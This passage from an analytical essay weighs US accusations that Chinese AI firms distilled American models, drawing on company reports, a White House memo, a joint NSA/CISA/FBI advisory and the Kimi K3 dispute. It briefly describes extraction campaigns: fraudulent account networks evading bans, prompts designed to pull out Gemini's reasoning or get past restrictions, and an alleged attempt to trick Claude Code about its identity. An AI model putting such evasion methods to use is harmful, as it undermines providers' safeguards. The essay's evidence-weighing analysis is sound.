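Each theft conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

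On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge had thrown out those convictions.

### Buying access through resellers

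The American company Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but customers there can get it through resellers known as "transfer stations". In May 2026, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented these resellers operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Outsiders can check this claim more easily than most because the resellers advertise.

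Many of the buyers are developers and enthusiasts who want a lower price. Someone in Shanghai who pays a reseller to use Claude to fix a web page breaks Anthropic's rules, but does not copy Claude's weights or train a competing model. The amount of Chinese traffic that passes through resellers is therefore a poor measure of distillation.

### How distillation works

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for instance, uses its larger Gemini models to train the cheaper Gemini Flash. The disputes are about companies that distil a competitor's model. The American companies' terms of service forbid this, but people disagree about whether it is theft.

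A company that wants its model to get better at fixing software can send an American model, say, 100,000 faulty programs and train its own model on the corrections and explanations it gets back. It can also have the American model grade its model's attempts, then train its model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Both methods require a capable model to start with. Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot give anyone a competitor's whole model.

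The accusations became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled American ones. That month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not present it. OpenAI also began raising its concerns privately.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new, disguised ways of getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). According to Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its restrictions.

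Google published its findings the same day in the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to TechInformed, one campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, which could help train another model. Tech Newsday's *Google says Gemini targeted by large-scale AI cloning attempts* (2026) reports that Google thought such campaigns were largely commercially motivated.

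### What Anthropic reported

Eleven days later, Anthropic gave the fullest account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or around 700 per account. The split among the companies was very uneven.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What it wanted from Claude | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
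|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, interpreting images | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and using tools | Data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

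DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the earlier accusations, accounted for by far the fewest exchanges, but its requests may still have been valuable. It asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces examples that show how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

The totals do not show how much any company's models improved. If each of MiniMax's 13 million answers had been 1,000 words long, together they would have been 13 billion words, less than 1% of the several trillion words on which leading companies train their models. But a small set of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, and Anthropic did not report how many of the answers the companies used.

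Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the companies. It based this on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same activity. The post includes one prompt, which approximates those Anthropic received, and no logs or account records. In the prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would be an ordinary request on its own. According to Anthropic, variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

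The real evidence is therefore the pattern, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it mostly published descriptions of the evidence. It had a plausible reason to withhold detailed records, since they would help distillers avoid detection.

Anthropic's account of MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers often switch to new models quickly, so the switch is persuasive evidence only if Anthropic was right that the accounts were working together.

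Resellers make it harder to tell who is behind a request. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two when it counted exchanges.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports about DeepSeek partly support each other, because each company sees different traffic. Toner concluded that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese distillation. She added that public information did not show how much it had helped, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies were keeping up. Anthropic went further and wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

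### The White House memorandum

The government adopted the companies' accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memorandum described proxy accounts that evaded detection and prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. Kratsios also warned that distillers could deliberately remove a model's security protections, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

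According to PC Gamer, which cites the Financial Times, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities "principally based in China" were responsible. The public had to take this information on trust. Axios described the accused as "China-backed actors", but being based in China does not mean that the Chinese government supports them.

In the same week, Reuters reported on a State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In the cable, the department told American diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

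### The advisory by three agencies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process, over millions of exchanges. They listed the American models each company had used and the skills it had tried to copy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude.

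The agencies wrote in their summary that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and in the section on attribution that China's AI sector had turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither phrase means that Beijing ordered, paid for or helped with the campaigns. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction and offered Beijing's awareness as an inference.

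American intelligence analysts use a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the three agencies were following that scale, they allowed a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know. Knowing can also mean only having heard the accusations, as any official in Beijing who followed the news would have by the end of February 2026.

The agencies were much bolder about the importance of distillation, calling it the "critical core" of the six companies' development of AI models and citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. But scale only shows how much effort a company put into distillation. To measure how much of its models' ability came from distillation, the agencies would need to know how the models performed without the distilled data.

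The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Two of the 12 came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so the agencies may have had a later version in mind and given the wrong end date. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to use it. These oddities make it hard to work out which answers were used to train which model, but they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

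The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not offer an alternative figure.

Several of the advisory's findings match what Anthropic had published in February, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies also cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The advisory is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the companies' claims, and readers cannot tell how much the agencies discovered for themselves. Similarly, several reports in President Bush's briefings on Iraq could come from one source.

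### Replies from Beijing and the companies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "baseless", according to a Reuters report carried by GMA Network, and "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. It also said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. In these replies, the embassy did not address the details of the accusations.

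DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusations in February. In September, none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the claims, since a company that expects sanctions or a lawsuit has good reason to say nothing.

DeepSeek had earlier denied intentionally using synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. The denial does not mention Claude or Gemini. It also does not rule out unintentional use, which could happen because many web pages contain text generated with ChatGPT.

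### The claims and the public evidence

| Claim | Source | Public evidence | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves could copy frontier weights | RAND; Toner | Analysis of companies' security; no theft of frontier weights among the cases Toner listed in April 2026 | Any theft that a victim missed or concealed |
| Hackers took secrets from OpenAI and data from Mercor | Toner | Press reports | Exactly what they took |
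| Ding stole Google's trade secrets | Justice Department | An 11-day trial and seven convictions that the judge upheld, now under appeal | Whether anyone in China received the documents |
| Ding acted for China's government | An FBI official | The same trial; the judge found the evidence of intent insufficient | Any evidence that prosecutors did not bring to court |
| Resellers give people in China access to Claude | Qian; Anthropic | Resellers' open advertising | How much of the traffic is distillation |
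| DeepSeek distils OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Descriptions of its methods | Account records and requests |
| Somebody sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning | Google Threat Intelligence Group | A description of the campaign | Who sent the prompts |
| Three Chinese companies held 16 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic | Totals, a description of the methods and one approximate prompt | Logs, account records and how many answers the companies used |
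| Entities mainly in China run industrial-scale campaigns | White House | The memorandum's description of the methods | The "information" it cites |
| Distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' work on AI models | NSA, CISA and FBI | Lists of models, skills and methods | The underlying records and any measure of how much distillation helped |
| The Chinese government likely knew | NSA, CISA and FBI | The agencies' statement | The basis for it |

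## Which mechanisms fit the claims about AI theft

In 2011, Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, extended the comparison with Iraq to computer security in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* They argued that officials and consultants were predicting catastrophic cyberattacks while offering little evidence the public could check, and that security companies stood to gain from the alarm. They also complained that the warnings conflated espionage, crime, vandalism and war. They wanted the government to declassify more evidence and treat these dangers separately.

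Claims about AI theft invite the same confusion. There is good evidence that Chinese companies have distilled American models, but none of the thefts on Toner's list involved a frontier model's weights. The White House memorandum of April 2026 was about distillation. Yet the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreign entities were "cracking into the United States's networks" to extract the models. Distillers send questions through accounts, so they don't need to break into a network. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* groups distillation, direct theft and sabotage into one campaign. China may be doing all three, but evidence of distillation does not show that it is doing the other two.

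### Reported acts and predicted harms

Worst-case framing poorly describes the main claims about distillation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported what they say people had already done to their models. RAND and Toner presented weight theft as a possibility, so the framing appears only when somebody repeats such a warning as news of a theft.

Claims about what distillation leads to are more likely to be exaggerated. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that distillation matters. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares that total with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to train R1, and writes that even a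 third of it would be larger "by orders of magnitude".

A third of the total is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, 8 to 21 times the size of the R1 dataset, or about one order of magnitude larger. The three companies also took very unequal shares. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they contained about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The comparison fits MiniMax much better because it accounted for most of the exchanges.

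CNAS also argues that the scale of the distillation suggests it works. These companies compete fiercely and know what they are doing, so distilling this much for no benefit would be a "remarkable strategic error". Team B reasoned similarly about Soviet submarine detectors, but the inference is safer here because a company can find out within weeks whether distilled answers improve its model, and stop if they don't. CNAS adds that Chinese researchers have spoken of relying on shortcuts, and that the research group Epoch AI found that distillation improved some publicly available models on particular tests. This is decent evidence that distillation helps, but much weaker evidence of how much, because a company might be willing to pay for a small improvement.

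Researchers could measure the benefit directly only by training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled answers. CNAS explains that they lack the starting model and the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If an American model solves 80 problems out of 100 and a Chinese one solves 70, the Chinese model might have solved 67 without distillation, or only 40, but outsiders see a score of 70 in either case.

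The performance gap between US and Chinese models is also weak evidence about theft. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, tracks the gap in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, using an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Both countries' models were improving throughout, for many reasons, and SCSP warns against inferring a cause from the narrowing.

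The predictions about military use have more evidence behind them than the word "could" suggests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But nobody has shown how much less useful those systems would be if DeepSeek had never distilled anything. Midway through, the article says extracted capabilities "can flow" into Chinese military systems. By the end it says they "will likely flow" there, with no new evidence in between. CNAS comes closest to worst-case framing when it writes that more capable Chinese AI will make hacking faster and put "millions of Americans at direct risk". It gives no probability and does not say how much of the added risk would come from distillation.

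### Company logs and classified files

Secret evidence fits these claims best, since the companies and the government have described their evidence publicly but withheld the records. But a company's logs are easier to check than most intelligence. Anthropic could show an auditor or a court its account records with unrelated customers' names removed, while a government could not do the same with evidence from a spy in Beijing.

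Other companies hold some of the same evidence. According to CNAS, a developer can see the prompts, account details, internet addresses and usage patterns on its own service, but a distiller may spread its requests over several services. Some customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises not to share their questions and answers with the model's maker. The accused companies also know what they sent. An accused company that had not distilled Claude could invite an auditor to inspect its training data, though it would have to expose its own secrets.

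Companies, like governments, can mislead by choosing what to release. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil each other's models. Anthropic's February post named three Chinese companies and gave no figures for American ones, so readers can't tell how unusual it was to collect as many of Claude's answers as the Chinese companies did. A better reason to single them out is that they used fraudulent accounts, with new ones replacing those that Anthropic banned.

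By October, SCSP put the total at 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It had grown because Anthropic had accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges in a little over six weeks. SCSP labels all these figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified, so the larger total is no better supported than the earlier one.

The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI added two companies, StepFun and Z.AI, and the authority of agencies that can collect their own intelligence. It also included odd, specific details, such as the claim that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software work and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. Such details are useful because Anthropic or MiniMax could confirm or contradict them. But the agencies did not publish the records. Unlike a National Intelligence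 Estimate, an advisory of this kind has no customary place for dissent, so the public would probably not know if analysts at one agency doubted that distillation was so important.

Politicisation is harder to assess. The White House endorsed the accusation in April, five months before the agencies did, much as Vice President Cheney declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the estimate existed. This timing doesn't show whether officials pressed the agencies for support or the agencies simply needed time to investigate, and there is no public evidence of pressure.

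### The argument over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot had released its own model, Kimi K3, a week earlier. In April Kratsios had written of campaigns to "distill" American models, but in July he wrote of "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist".

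Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and objected that the officials had offered no justification. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, pointed out that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

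The joke leaves out that some people were using Fable 5 before July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 24 June that Anthropic had shut off access to the model about two weeks earlier, after the Commerce Department put it under export controls. Distilled answers can also be used in the last stages of training. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 contributed to most of K3's training, but Moonshot could still have used it to improve a nearly finished model.

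In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed one case of illicit distillation involving the company's most powerful classes of model. The three agencies wrote that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. So the accusation has more support than it had in July, although the public still has only the accusers' word. The critics were right about what Kratsios had shown at the time.

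### Two claims under Kaufmann's tests

Anthropic makes the best-supported claim, that three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development has much weaker support.

| Kaufmann's test | 16 million exchanges (Anthropic) | "Critical core" (NSA, CISA and FBI) |
|---|---|---|
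| Outside the range of expert opinion | No. Experts who disagree about policy accept that large campaigns probably took place | Probably. Experts say nobody has measured the contribution |
| Worst case on unrelated issues | No. Anthropic reported a very small figure for DeepSeek, the best-known company | No. The agencies said only that Beijing "likely" knew |
| Double standards for evidence | Hard to tell without figures for American distillers | Partly. They treat large campaigns as proof of importance, but do not treat small ones as evidence against it |
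| Circular logic | No | No, but the inference from scale is weak |

Experts disagree widely about the second claim. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies were keeping up, while CNAS considers it a major strategic threat. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) called its influence on Chinese models "plausibly significant". The agencies stated that distillation was the core, which is more than any of these writers would say. The agencies may have measurements that outside experts have not seen. If they don't, their claim is inflated, because it is much more certain than the evidence allows.

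Kaufmann's test concerns double standards in the use of evidence, and the best example here is DeepSeek. Its models are among China's strongest, but it accounted for under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted in February. If a large number of exchanges shows that a company depends on distillation, a small number should count as evidence that it doesn't. The agencies could reply that DeepSeek also distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but they gave no counts for those. China's commerce ministry alleged a different double standard, in conduct, when it responded to the advisory by accusing Washington of hypocrisy because American companies distil models too, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times.

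Anthropic's claim holds up well partly because it is narrow. Like the agencies, the company lacked the measurements needed to support its broader claim that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American capabilities.

### Is distillation theft?

The word "theft" makes distillation sound like the copying of weights. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that it is the wrong word, because a distiller never gets inside the model and American law offers little that the distiller could have stolen:

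- Copyright can protect a company's software, but distillation does not copy the software. The model's answers usually have no human author, so nobody owns the copyright in them.
- Patents protect particular inventions, and the AI companies have not claimed that distillers infringe any.
- A trade secret has to be something its owner tries to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get Claude's answers.

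The trade-secret argument is the most open to dispute. Someone who runs thousands of coordinated accounts may learn things about a model that no ordinary customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an American appeals court let a company pursue a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of life-insurance quotes from a public website. Sokhansanj thinks the case is a poor guide because it involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

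Distillers break the companies' terms of service, but that alone doesn't make them thieves, any more than using a false birthday to open an account makes someone a thief. Sokhansanj thinks the most likely crime is in how distillers get access. Under the main American anti-hacking law, a forbidden purpose is generally not enough for a conviction, but getting past a barrier with false credentials may be. So if Anthropic bans a company and the company opens new accounts under invented names, the false names put it in more legal danger than training on the model's answers does.

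Congress has drawn a similar line in the text of its bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, though not in the title. An amendment from the bill's sponsor, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, calls authorised training on a model's outputs a legitimate research method, "fundamentally distinct" from what the bill punishes.

CNAS and Just Security mainly answer that distillation does harm whatever people call it. CNAS points out that American companies have spent heavily to protect their weights, and that distillation bypasses those defences. It also saves Chinese companies computing power, which American export controls have made scarce, and once one of them has distilled an American model, others can distil the result. Just Security adds that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. If the company then publishes the weights, anyone can use the model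 to plan a cyberattack or develop a weapon. But a company could leave out safeguards without distilling anything, so the added danger again depends on how much ability distillation transfers.

The two sides disagree less about the law than their wording suggests. Just Security uses the phrase "industrial-scale theft", but it also considers the trade-secret theory untested and the anti-hacking law a more direct fit. Its case rests on national security, as it says when it addresses the charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books (Fortune, 2026). Just Security replies that courts can deal with American companies' misconduct, and that the government still has an interest in what reaches the Chinese military. This answers the charge well. The settlement also has no bearing on whether Anthropic counted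 the exchanges correctly.

The sources disagree mainly about how much to do before anyone has measured the effect of distillation. Sokhansanj supports detecting fraudulent accounts, letting companies share information and prosecuting people who evade bans, but wants more research before the government restricts models themselves. CNAS thinks policymakers cannot wait for complete information. Just Security would first restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then impose full financial sanctions if they did not stop, though it acknowledges that China might retaliate by withholding minerals. Blocking false accounts has few drawbacks and makes sense even if distillation matters only a little, just as moving the bombers made sense at a 5% risk of attack. Full sanctions are harder to justify without knowing how large a benefit they would take away.

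### Agreement in Congress

On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model theft bill 43 to 0. The same day, Toner testified at a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, said China was trying to steal AI models "because it is behind us in the race for AI".

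The vote looks less remarkable beside the others that day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists 22 bills. Ten of them passed with no votes against, eight by 44 to 0 and two by 43 to 0. But members split 25 to 19 on a bill about who may propose export rules, and 36 to 8 on one to restrict exports of chip-making equipment.

Friedman's argument about who pays predicts some of this. The model theft bill would mostly hurt Chinese companies, which have no votes in Congress, while limits on chip-making equipment would reduce American manufacturers' sales. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted that both industry and the White House would object to the package, and mentioned the limits on chip tools in particular. But the pattern doesn't always hold. In January the committee voted 42 to 2 to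 restrict sales of AI chips, even though this would hurt American chipmakers and the White House opposed it, according to Roll Call (2026).

That January vote also counts against the simple view that Congress follows the president. Elite cueing fits better if the cue is the general message that China is a dangerous rival. Rosenberg described this before most of the theft claims appeared. Leaders of both parties had come to see China as the main foreign threat, and members of Congress introduced six times as many bills about China in 2021 as in 2013. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 35% in 2005 to 82% in 2022. In the 2020 election, Donald Trump and Joe Biden each accused the other of being weak on China.

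Under these conditions politicians risk much more by understating a Chinese threat than by overstating one. Rosenberg expected many to emphasise the danger sincerely and some to inflate it. A leader who has called distillation a heist may find it hard to settle for modest measures, because opponents can ask why the thieves are being treated so leniently. Truman faced this problem over aid to China. Zilan Qian, who studied the resellers, says in the ASIS International article that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

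The visible dissenters were mostly outside elected politics and included AI researchers, legal writers such as Sokhansanj, Moonshot's staff and the Chinese government. Americans also heard much of the case against the Iraq War from foreigners. But a unanimous vote can also mean that a claim is sound, and the claim about AI theft was better supported by public evidence than the claim that Iraq was close to a nuclear weapon. Senators also heard a qualified account in Toner's testimony on the day of the vote.

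### What the public thinks

The polls are about AI leadership and chip exports, so they measure belief in the theft claims only indirectly.

| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center (2026), June | 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats say being the AI leader is important |
| AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* | 66% support, and 13% oppose, a bill to tighten oversight of exports of advanced chips and technology; 72% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats are in favour |
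| Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, April 2026 | Most voters prefer stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead |

Two of these results need some caution. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people are likely to approve of a bill that a pollster describes as protecting the country. The parties also differ more on whether leadership matters than on whether to control exports, and someone who cares little about winning a race may still object to helping a rival.

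RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* offers the best clue about cueing. People who knew more about AI were no more or less worried that China might lead the world in it. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China. If so, most people will probably judge a claim about distillation by their existing view of the accused country rather than by how distillation works.

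There is little sign of public alarm on the scale of 2002, though. The Change Research result suggests that a warning about China does not automatically override other concerns about AI. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar finding from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists and writers who want limits on AI. Elite cueing therefore explains the agreement in Congress better than it explains public opinion.

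### Who gains, and who would rather keep quiet

American AI companies have an interest in restricting Chinese rivals that charge much less. According to Axios, a model from Z.AI matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one June 2026 comparison, at about a fifth of the cost. Sokhansanj notes that in May, while President Trump was visiting China, Anthropic published a policy paper highlighting distillation. New rights over a model's answers would also protect the companies from American competitors and from researchers who publish their own models.

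The companies also have reasons to say less than they know. A company that admits a break-in may lose customers, face lawsuits, and provoke the government into controlling its products. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from every customer when the Commerce Department restricted it, and Axios reported that American companies might hesitate to show their best models for fear of more intervention.

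These motives may lead companies to talk up distillation and stay quiet about weight theft. Distillation is not very embarrassing to report, because the victim can say its model was so good that others cheated to copy it, whereas stolen weights would mean the company had failed to guard its most valuable property. The public record could therefore exaggerate distillation and understate weight theft.

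Cloud companies have less reason to look for either. They sell access to American models, and CNAS points out that they also host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. On the other side, Moonshot's employees want credit for their work, and developers who rely on distillation do not want Congress to outlaw it.

The government's motives are also mixed. The April memorandum came out a month before Trump's trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios. An accusation of theft might have given him leverage or soured the talks. Kratsios conceded in the memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, which officials who wanted only to frighten people would probably have left out.

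### What could settle the question

Satellites settled the missile gap dispute because it was about how many missiles existed, which photographs could show. The claim that Chinese companies sent millions of requests is also about a quantity, and an independent auditor could check it by comparing the records of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the cloud companies. If the same networks of accounts appeared in the companies' separately kept records, the case for coordinated campaigns would be very strong. The three agencies recommended that companies share such information to catch distillers, and sharing it would also let outsiders test the accusation.

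No photograph could show how much distillation helped, because that depends on how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, study the question, and CNAS proposes controlled experiments on smaller models. Both would narrow the plausible answers, though CNAS warns that results from small models may not hold for large ones, or for the methods companies use a year later. Researchers could also watch what happens when distillers lose access to American models. If American companies shut them out for six months and Chinese progress barely slowed, it would be hard to keep claiming that distillation was the core of that progress.

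The accused are also easier to examine than the Soviet missile force was. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can test what the models can do. Their engineers talk to reporters and write papers, and some change employers.

In another respect, checking the claims is harder now. After the invasion of Iraq, a Senate committee could demand the agencies' files and compare them with what officials had said. Much of the evidence about distillation belongs to private companies, which have no general duty to explain themselves to voters. Congress could summon them, but it has less reason to investigate a claim that hasn't led to a war.

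The best evidence that a model's weights had been stolen would be a copy of them. If a foreign company released a model whose weights closely matched those of an unpublished American model, experts could establish the theft quickly. Requiring companies to report break-ins to the government would reveal some other cases, but only those the victims had noticed. A thief who copied a model unnoticed and ran it privately could avoid both kinds of detection.
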